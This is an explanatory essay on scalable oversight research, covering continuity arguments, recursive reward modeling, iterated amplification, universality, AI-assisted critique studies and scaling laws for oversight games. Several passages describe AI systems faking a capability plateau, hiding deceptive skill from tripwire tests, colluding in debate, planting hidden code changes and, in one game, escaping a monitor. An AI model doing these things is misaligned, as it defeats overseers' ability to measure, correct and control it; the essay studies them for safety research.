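# Whether AI oversight methods assume that stronger systems differ from their overseers only in degree

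## Differences in degree and differences in kind

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than the people or weaker AI systems supervising them. Ordinary supervision depends on recognizing good work. For example, a developer asks people to rate a chatbot's answers and trains the model toward the answers they prefer, which helps only while the raters can tell a right answer from one that merely looks right. Scalable oversight aims to keep supervision reliable when raters can no longer do this. The overseer is the person or weaker system that does the judging, and the capability gap is how much better the stronger system is than the overseer at the task.

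A recent case from mathematics shows how wide the gap can be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof was source code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a prose version at about 60,000 pages. A mathematician reading twenty pages every working day would need about twelve years to finish it.

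A number theorist cannot tell by reading the proof whether it is right. Within a day, however, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of formal mathematics, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on four grounds. Experts had vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the library's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a separate set of checks, listed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on all 175,187 modules of the code. He ran them with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that had helped to find the proof, but the checkers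 were independent programs.

This was possible because the statement was short enough for people to vet and the checker's verdict did not depend on trusting the prover. Most work has neither. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. The problem is worse outside mathematics, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes a business plan honest or a research program safe.

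Researchers have four main families of methods for overseeing AI systems stronger than their overseers. In recursive reward modeling, people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, use the assistants to help them judge harder tasks, and repeat. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers before a judge who may know much less than either. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on a weaker overseer's labels, mistakes included, in the hope that the model will do better than its labels. In capability evaluations, developers test new systems for dangerous abilities so that they can add safeguards or stop in time. Each family relies on some assumption about the capability gap, usually called "continuity."

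### Four meanings of continuity

People use the word "kind" to make at least four different claims, and someone with good evidence for one can easily believe they have evidence for the others.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes continuity in inputs, meaning that capability rises smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, with no large jumps. This doesn't guarantee continuity in time, meaning that capability rises smoothly by the calendar, because the inputs themselves can speed up. Suppose that each doubling of research effort adds one point to a capability score, and that AI systems take over the research, so that a doubling that used to take a year now takes a week. The score still rises one point per doubling, but it now rises fifty-two points a year instead of one.

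Both of those claims describe the path of AI development. A third claim concerns one overseer and one system at one moment. The gap between them is a difference in degree if the overseer could close it with more time, explanation or trusted help, and a difference in kind if no help would be enough. The answer can depend on what the overseer has to judge. Trusted software made it possible to confirm in a day that the Riemann proof is correct, so that gap was one of degree. But why the hypothesis is true is still unclear to the people who checked the proof. Alpöge bets that most of the proof is unnecessary, and if he is right, a shorter, readable explanation may exist. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof ought to be shareable and give people insight, so for them, knowing only that a proof is correct leaves out what matters.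 By contrast, Anthropic reports that when Claude produced an earlier set of results on the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to understand it and relate it to previous results, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

The remaining claim is that oversight degrades gradually, so that as the gap between the overseer and the system grows, the overseer's judgments get slightly worse at each step rather than suddenly becoming worthless.

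Gradual change can produce a difference in kind. No generation between the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and a living number theorist differed sharply from its parents, but no amount of teaching will enable a chimpanzee to referee a paper on the zeta function. The same problem could arise if an overseer can keep seven interdependent facts in mind at once and a system's arguments require one more such fact every year. If the arguments can be split into pieces of seven facts or fewer, the overseer can still judge them piece by piece, a strategy known as decomposition. If they can't be split, she will be unable to follow them once they require eight facts, even though that year's increase was no larger than any other.

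A sudden jump can produce a large difference that is still only one of degree. Suppose a company moves an existing model to new chips that run it a thousand times faster. The model now produces a thousand times as many pages per day, but it could have written any of them before the move, and an overseer who could judge its work then still can. The volume is a serious problem for her, but a different one from being unable to follow what the model writes.

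Whether oversight degrades gradually is a separate question from whether a system differs from its overseer in degree or in kind. In the online discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement), a commenter gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in a booster rocket got too cold before launch, and such seals either hold back the hot gas or let it through. Oversight can also fail suddenly. An interrogator who catches lies by looking for contradictions may catch fewer and fewer as the liar improves, or may catch nearly all of them until the liar learns to keep a story consistent, and then catch none. By contrast, the Lean checkers' verdicts on proofs are as reliable for a prover far beyond human ability as for a student.

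The gap can also widen through smooth growth, without any jumps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines C_AI(t) as the capability of AI systems at time t and C_control(t) as the capability of the people and safeguards that control them, both on one fixed scale. The gap is G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), and it grows whenever dC_AI/dt is greater than dC_control/dt. If AI capability gains five points a year and control gains three, a gap that starts at zero reaches twenty points after ten years. The paper adds that a growing gap need not be large or ever cross a safety boundary. The formula also doesn't show whether an overseer could still close those twenty points with help, because subtraction on a single scale treats every gap as one of degree.

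### Steps and steep slopes

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that much of the disagreement over AI safety stems from intuitions about continuity. Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes a true step from a steep slope. The Heaviside function is a true step, equal to 0 for all values of x below zero and 1 for all values above it. A steep slope can look the same from a distance. For example, the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where k sets the steepness, looks like a step if k is 1,000 and x is measured in years and graphed over a few of them. But the curve passes through every value between 0 and 1, and it climbs from 10 to 90 percent of its height over a width of about 4.4/k, or roughly a day and a half.

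The difference matters to Kulveit because a slope includes moderately strong systems, and systems that try to deceive but are bad at it. People who picture a step see only weak systems, which are harmless but useless for safety research, and strong ones, which would be useful but are already lethal. The intermediate systems give researchers more than one try, because they can test ideas on systems that resemble the dangerous ones and survive the failures. Researchers can also try to bootstrap, by aligning a system about as capable as they are (getting it to pursue the aims they intend) and then using it to help keep its successors aligned. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the same point with the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, and argues that continuity helps in this way even when progress is fairly fast.

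Developers can also get warning from intermediate systems. Kulveit imagines a developer who trains a large model and keeps testing it on "tripwires," tasks that measure skill at deception. If that skill grows continuously, no single training step turns a model that is hopeless at deceiving people into one that can defeat them, and the developer can notice the scores rising faster and slow down or halt. He does not claim this solves alignment. In his view, people could align individual systems almost perfectly and still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on in the world.

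Commenters on the post doubted that the distinction matters in practice. One asked about a climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) in 24 hours. This commenter expected people to waste the time if they had two years, but thought thirty years would be different. In the commenter's example, somebody thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts a training run that reaches preschooler level after one day and superintelligence after two. Capability rises without a break, but this seems to deliver none of the benefits on Kulveit's list.

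Kulveit gave two answers. First, an algorithm capable of this would probably have had predecessors that also learned fast and generalized widely, so the world would already look very different from ours just before the run. Second, the developer controls the training, and with a fast enough oversight loop could stop at roughly human level or choose to continue. Asked why anyone would have such a loop in place, he suggested that people might already have learned from a small AI disaster that the technology is dangerous.

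The second answer makes safety depend on how developers behave, since a continuous rise in capability only gives them the opportunity to stop. The objector thought that competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter saw a deeper difficulty, which was that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at around human level until it was far past that level. Developers can stop in time only if test scores track the system's real capability, and scores may not rise continuously even when capability does.

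A further comment states the objection most precisely, using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military planning term for the cycle of noticing a change and responding to it. The commenter argued that once a transition is shorter than the overseer's loop, continuous and discontinuous change are equivalent in practice. On the logistic curve, intermediate systems always exist, but they are useful only if 4.4/k is longer than the time it takes to see one, understand it and act. For a safety team that needs a month to interpret a test result, the day-and-a-half transition would effectively be discontinuous.

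The order of events may matter more than how suddenly AI capabilities grow. Kulveit had counted discontinuity as a strong component of thirteen points in a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be fatal by default. A commenter replied that several of these points don't require a sudden jump in capabilities. Even on a slow path, the commenter argued, people at some point stop being able to understand a system's internals, and at some point the system becomes able to kill everyone. On this reading, Yudkowsky claims that the loss of understanding comes first. Kulveit responded that he hoped for a path on which no single system ever gains the power to kill everyone. The commenter agreed that this would be desirable but doubted that it was realistic.

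The same dispute came back when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects replies from the book's reviewers. Clara Collier argued that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to reach the goal. The philosopher William MacAskill described a chain in which humans align a system slightly below human level, then work with that system to align the next, and so on. He also quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accepts that people must succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first system that could take over, but thinks they can learn from earlier failures. An opponent in the discussion answered that earlier systems may have been scheming undetected, in which case the first real test of every safety technique comes with the first system able to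 take over. Gradual progress therefore helps to the extent that failures in weak systems are visible and resemble those in strong ones, but it doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the classic statement of a gap in kind. It describes three forms that a greater-than-human intellect could take. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*).

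Speed alone produces a difference in degree, because a person could in principle retrace every step, but the difference can be extreme. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, Bostrom notes that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Retracing that day's work at human speed would take a thousand years, so an overseer would have to sample the work or rely on trusted help.

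Collective superintelligence looks easier to oversee. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, notes that this form does best on tasks that break into parts that many workers can complete at once. An overseer could in principle inspect the same parts one at a time, as decomposition requires, although the combined result can still be unsound even if each part is sound.

Quality superintelligence is the hard case for oversight because it can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot in practice do at all. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals, and to the one between people who have a certain cognitive capability and people who lack it. Slowing such a system down would not help an overseer who lacks the capability to follow its reasoning.

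With enough pencils, paper and patience, a person can carry out by hand any computation a computer can. Some argue that the difference between them is therefore one of speed and not of kind. But a person can follow instructions for a billion steps without knowing why the procedure is the right one, and an overseer needs to know that. Computing a model's output by hand would only reproduce it, which gives the overseer no new reason to trust it.

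A better objection is that the concept is vague. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence, and *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a given factor, as one can with speed. This makes a difference in kind hard to detect, since no test score marks where it begins. Bostrom also distinguishes the tasks a superintelligence can do directly from those it can do indirectly, and each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. For example, a system that is merely very fast might use its extra time to design one that is beyond us in kind.

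### The test for each method

For any oversight method, one can ask what must be true of the capability gap for the method to work, and what happens if that is false. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, explains why the answers are easy to miss. Engineers normally work within bounds, such as the heaviest load a bridge will carry, and get to try again if they fail. The post argues that alignment researchers can't count on either bounds or second chances, and that assuming a bound because it makes the problem solvable "is not an argument, just a wish." According to the post, researchers may instead find a solution that needs no bound, find evidence for a bound, or enforce one.

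Kulveit's tripwires show how the test works. They work only if weakly deceptive systems appear before strongly deceptive ones, developers can react faster than the skill grows, and test scores reflect what the system can do. If developers are too slow, they still see the alarm go off, but if the system has learned to hide its skill, the scores stay low and training continues.

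## Recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification

Recursive reward modeling builds on ordinary reward modeling, which trains two systems together. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate or compare an AI agent's behavior, and the agent learns by trial and error to do whatever the reward model scores highly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as a division of labor in which the user teaches the agent what to achieve and the agent works out how. For example, a user who could not have found the winning moves in a game of Go can still see who won.

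The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Errors in the reward model are serious because training pushes the agent toward them. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, an agent was trained against a frozen reward model, and its predicted score kept rising while its real game score fell sharply.

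Some outcomes are too hard for an unaided person to evaluate, such as a program in machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues propose a recursive way to evaluate them. The user trains an agent, A₁, on a task she can judge alone. A₁ then helps her judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps her judge A₃, and so on. To train an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, she could first train assistants that summarize a plot, check grammar or trace how a character develops. These jobs are narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

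### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a closely related method called iterated amplification. A human expert H works with several copies of an AI model X. H splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers. At first X answers at random, so the team is only as good as H alone. The developer then trains X to predict the team's answers. The improved X rejoins the team, which can now answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

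In recursive reward modeling, the helpers help a person judge an answer, while in the 2018 version of amplification they help her produce one, which the model then imitates. The imitating model learns to match the person and her helpers, and in one of the 2018 experiments it always scored slightly below them. An agent trained on rewards can find answers that none of them would have thought of, which makes it more useful but also lets it become more capable than its judge. The two methods overlap, however. Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use learned rewards.

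Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. The question of where an item is after twelve shuffles can be split into where it is after six and where an item starting from that place would be after six more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

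### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues compare the case for their method to a proof by induction. The base case is that people can train A₁ to behave as intended without help. The inductive step is that if one agent behaves as intended, people can use its help to train the next one to do the same. If both hold, every agent in the chain behaves as intended.

The inductive step depends on four conditions. Evaluating a task must be easier than doing it. The evaluation must split into narrower tasks that together cover everything, because the new agent may exploit any aspect that nobody checks. The new agent must not be too capable for the overseer and her helper to evaluate. Finally, mistakes must not grow from one agent to the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether this last condition holds, and even a small chance of failure per round compounds over many rounds.

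The best support for the premise that evaluating is easier than doing comes from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but a proposed trip can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have this asymmetry. Some tasks lack it, though. For example, a person who cannot answer a yes-or-no question gains little from seeing the word "yes." Leike and colleagues think evaluating becomes easier than answering if she also asks for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

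A task may be harder to check than it looks. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gives the example of a developer who asks an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. She can run the program to see whether it works, but a program that also manipulates the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals would pass the same test. Checking that the program does only what she asked is much harder. Christiano would have a smarter overseer inspect the weaker system's internal workings, which he agrees is a hard problem in its own right.

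The helpers' tasks can also depend on each other in a circle. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give the example that judging an answer about how to solve climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, and judging those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. The recursion only works if the helpers' tasks eventually become simple enough for a person to judge directly.

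### How large a step can be

Suppose that help from a system of capability c lets a person evaluate work by systems up to 1.5c. She can then evaluate a successor at 1.4c but not one at 3c, even if judging its work is far easier than doing it. She can evaluate the system at 3c by using two intermediate systems. The first, at 1.5c, raises her limit to 2.25c, and the second, at 2.25c, raises it to 3.375c. At this rate, overseeing a system at 100c takes eleven intermediates.

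This calculation assumes that each helper extends her reach by the same 50 percent. If the gain instead halves each time, the first helper adds 50 percent, the next 25 percent and the next 12.5 percent. Her reach grows from 1.5c to about 1.9c and then 2.1c, but it never passes 2.4c, however many systems she builds. The system at 3c therefore stays out of reach, even though each step is small. For small steps to be enough, the gain from each helper must not shrink too quickly as the systems grow stronger.

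Developers can make intermediate systems in several ways. Leike and colleagues list settings that raise or lower an agent's performance, including the number of training steps, model size and how far ahead the agent plans. The simplest way is to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, partway through training. If capability rises smoothly from c to 3c during training, some checkpoint lies close to 1.5c.

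A checkpoint halfway up in general capability may still be a poor assistant. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, large models improved their own summaries by revising them, while small models gained little or nothing. A checkpoint may also share the flaws it is supposed to find in its successor, because the same training produced both. Language models pose a further difficulty because they gain much of their ability from pretraining, when they learn to predict text without anyone judging their behavior. A developer who finishes pretraining before starting on oversight may already have the system at 3c, and would have to go back and turn earlier checkpoints into trustworthy assistants.

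Doing this at every stage would be expensive. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that judgments from people with AI help will be costly even for a single system, so it proposes using a cheaper monitor to check everything and send only the most suspicious cases for full review.

### When the work cannot be split

Intermediate systems don't help the overseer if a new system differs in kind from the earlier ones, so that neither she nor her helpers can judge its work, whether whole or in pieces. Adding more systems before that point delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

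Yudkowsky's main objection to amplification is that some ideas may not divide into parts that separate people can work out. He imagines a team whose members each work for a single day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asks how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday metaphor. The members could carry out the steps of a program that invents it, but they would understand it no better than a person following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters understands Chinese. If the team as a whole understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions cannot guide how the team uses it.

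Christiano agreed that trustworthy members can carry out an untrustworthy procedure, and that amplification fails if they do. But he doesn't think they do so automatically. He thinks particular optimization pressures make systems go wrong, and he hopes to build weak systems without those pressures and combine them without adding any. He attributed the remaining disagreement to different views on whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and proposed to settle it by experiment.

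Christiano and colleagues (2018) give reasons for optimism. A person comparing two designs for a city's transit system could ask copies of the model to estimate costs, forecast ridership on each route and search for risks, and then weigh the answers. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can still learn from it even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one. Human organizations often achieve much more than any of their members could alone, and copies of a model don't have office politics. But engineers in a successful company have studied for years and can keep a large design in mind, so the company's success doesn't show that people who each see a small piece for a day could do the same.

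### Universality

Christiano tried to state exactly what an overseer would need in order to avoid such failures. His condition, universality, is roughly that the overseer and her helpers together know everything that the trained system knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he defines this using probabilities. Let A be the overseer with her helpers and C the system. E_A[X] is A's estimate of some quantity X, and E_C[X] is an estimate that one could reasonably read off from C's behavior. An observer with her own expectations E learns some fact Φ about both sets of estimates. A dominates C in her eyes if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ,

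E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)].

A dominates C if an observer who knows what A thinks wouldn't change her mind on learning what C thinks. Suppose A gives a bridge a 90 percent chance of standing for fifty years, while C's behavior implies 40 percent. If A dominates C, the observer who hears both numbers still believes 90. If the lower number changes her estimate, she thinks C has information that A lacks. An oversight method is universal if the overseer A it produces dominates every system C, under every reasonable way of reading C's beliefs, when A's resources can grow with C's complexity.

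Christiano hopes that an overseer can achieve universality with a constant multiple of the system's resources. If so, a computer design with a hidden backdoor would not fool her, because she and her helpers would know about any backdoor that worked. Universality would rule out a difference in kind between the overseer and the systems she trains.

The hardest case for Christiano is a system that works well for reasons nobody understands. He imagines a stock market forecaster that fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reads its prediction off one corner. The other numbers may encode accurate beliefs about the world, but the overseer has to discover which fact each row stands for. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than the search that found the forecaster, though he warns that an understandable argument for why such a method works may be much longer than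 the method itself. He also thinks none of the practical versions he lists would be universal without further ideas.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises the same difficulty with a human example. HCH is an idealized form of amplification in which a person can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was known for solving problems by sudden insight. Given a puzzle about house numbers on a street, he answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of puzzles. A team of ordinary reasoners would have to work out the steps behind an insight that came to him without them. If that takes more than a constant multiple of the effort it took Ramanujan, the overseer falls further behind as systems improve.

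Other objections concern the definition. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that nobody can deduce the beliefs of an imperfectly rational agent from its outputs, so whoever interprets the agent partly decides what it believes. *nuances with ascription universality* adds that the definition should cover the beliefs of systems that helped create the one under review. Another commenter asked why anyone should trust the verdict of an observer who knows less than they do. Christiano thought people should be fairly happy with a guarantee that an AI looks safe to someone who knows little chemistry, but granted that such an AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen.

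Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) later restated the problem without the formalism in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans lead to pictures of happy people by tampering with the cameras. The model's internal calculations may contain information about the tampering, but an overseer who sees only the predicted pictures has no access to it. They described getting such information out of a model as an open problem.

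### Summaries of books and critiques of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) was the first large test of recursive oversight with real people. Its system cut a novel into passages and summarized each one. It then joined the summaries in batches, typically of ten to thirteen, and summarized each batch, repeating this until one summary of the whole book remained. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. They therefore didn't have to read the whole book, which would have made each judgment more than fifty times as expensive.

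Wu and colleagues then tested the system on forty popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent, but on average it did significantly worse than people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the partial summaries the system built them from, because errors accumulated as the system combined them.

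Some of the errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes such as growing resentment, which a novelist may build from details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Every chapter summary could then be accurate and the summary of the whole book still omit the theme. The errors arose on a task where the judges lacked only time, since any of them could have read the book.

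Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries, with or without eight critiques written by a model. On summaries written by the same model, people found a flaw in 54 percent of cases without help and 78 percent with it. Help also lowered their average rating of the summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Showing people more criticisms might simply make them accept bad ones, so the researchers also had writers plant flaws. People found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with help, while the share of valid criticisms barely changed, at 73 and 71 percent. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took them about ten minutes at most.

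The same study measured the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them. The researchers used two methods to choose between two of the model's answers to a question. The first kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw, and the second kept the answer whose critique people found less serious. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't manage to explain. The first method did better on summaries, where larger models did not close the gap, and on a logic puzzle. The second did better on addition and reading comprehension.

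This result matters for universality because an overseer who relies on written critiques gets only what the model can put into words. But the gap could exist even if the model has no hidden knowledge of particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might mark an answer down because it recognizes the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, without having found a mistake in that answer.

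### Newer work on AI-assisted evaluation

Later critic models outperformed paid human reviewers on some tasks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the models caught about as many real bugs as the models did alone and reported fewer false ones.

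Leike and colleagues imagined an agent that writes research papers and another that helps people review them, an example that has since become practical. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the AI conference AAAI-26 used an AI system to review 22,977 submissions in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy. On a new benchmark, the system also found more weaknesses than a simple AI reviewer did. The survey is weaker evidence than the benchmark, since a reader who can't find the errors in a paper may not notice that a review has missed them.

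Sharing an assistant can also make judges less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which four people rated a paper with the help of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have settled real disagreements or anchored all four people to one view, and four ratings are not enough to tell which. Anchoring would be a serious problem for the recursion, because one mistake by the helper could mislead every judge at once. To guard against this, the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) put the AI assistant's findings in a separate box with a warning that the information could be misleading.

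Another approach divides the judging among specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert by using labels that only rule an answer out. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. Suppose each question has K possible answers and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, picked at random. An AI system with accuracy a will then choose the excluded answer with probability q = (1 − a)/(K − 1), so a = 1 − (K − 1)q. If there are five options and the system picks the excluded one 5 percent of the time, its accuracy is 80 percent. This method works without anyone knowing the correct answers, as long as an expert can identify a wrong answer to each question.

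AI companies may not yet use any of these methods to supervise their strongest systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no documented case of a leading company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

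## A numerical model of oversight in stages

Recursive reward modeling depends on many small steps being safer than one large one, but the inductive argument for it includes no estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this probability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. Language models played both sides, and the researchers used the results to calculate how often a whole chain of overseers would succeed.

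### Ratings and the capability curve

Engels and colleagues rated the models with Elo scores, a system that chess players use. The difference between two players' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. If the overseer's score is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

When scores are equal, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24 percent of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9 percent. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 points to everyone's score doesn't change them.

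Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The researchers also gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, based on its results against the other models. They then looked at how skill at a game depends on general capability.

The expected curve of game rating against general capability has three parts. Below some minimum capability g₁, a model can't really play, so its rating stays flat, just as a slightly brighter toddler still can't win at chess. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises linearly, so E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁), where E₁ is the rating on the lower flat part and α is the number of game points gained per general point. Above g₂ the rating is flat again because play can't improve any further; for example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if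 one is far more intelligent.

To check this shape, the researchers used a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three parts of the curve, with some scatter among the weaker models. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had already reported a similar shape in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with different amounts of computing power. Play was random at the low end, improved smoothly once the networks had enough computing power, and then leveled off.

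### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then turned to four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers are five villagers who try to work out which of the six players is secretly working against them, and the players vote on whom to remove. In debate, two models argue over three rounds, and the overseer is the judge. In the code-review game, one model alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong result on one particular input, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains a hidden change. In the war game, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates events and decides at the end whether the AI got out.

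For each game, the researchers fitted lines to the ratings. They used the lines to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, with the best number of intermediate stages.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general capability rises | Opponent's rating as general capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
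| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Code review | Rises very little | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| War game | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games because a judge who guesses at random is right 50 percent of the time, while random players almost never win the other three. The judge in debate does less than two percentage points better than chance. As the gap widens, success in debate settles at about 50 percent, while in the other games it falls toward zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, according to the researchers' blog post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*.

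The slopes determine whether the overseer or its opponent gains more as AI improves. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that favor the overseer from the start and that help the overseer more than the opponent as capability grows. Debate seems to meet the second condition, but the evidence that its line rises is mixed. In the researchers' tests, judges improved with general capability on three of the four question sets and stayed mostly flat on the fourth. In a later experiment with programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) replaced the judge with a stronger model and found almost no change in how well it judged the same debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate made human judges more accurate but gave most weaker AI judges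 no comparable benefit.

The success rates are also extrapolated. The tested models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines past that range and assumed that no rating would level off.

In the code-review game, stronger models did better as opponents because more of their altered programs worked as intended. They were no better at hiding the changes, and overseers caught their working alterations about as often as those of weaker models. The share of alterations that work can't exceed 100 percent, so the opponents' line should eventually flatten unless stronger models also become better at hiding changes. If it does flatten, the 10 percent figure would be too pessimistic.

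Other simplifications could make the estimates too optimistic. The researchers prompted models to deceive rather than training them to, which they acknowledge is less realistic. They also assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, although advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The altered programs were simpler than real attacks, which can spread across many files. In the war game, a model only had to describe an escape plan that convinced the narrator, which is a poor guide to whether it could carry one out.

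### Chaining the stages

Engels and colleagues use the term nested scalable oversight for a chain in which each overseen model becomes the next overseer. The chain works only if every stage does, so the researchers multiply the chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

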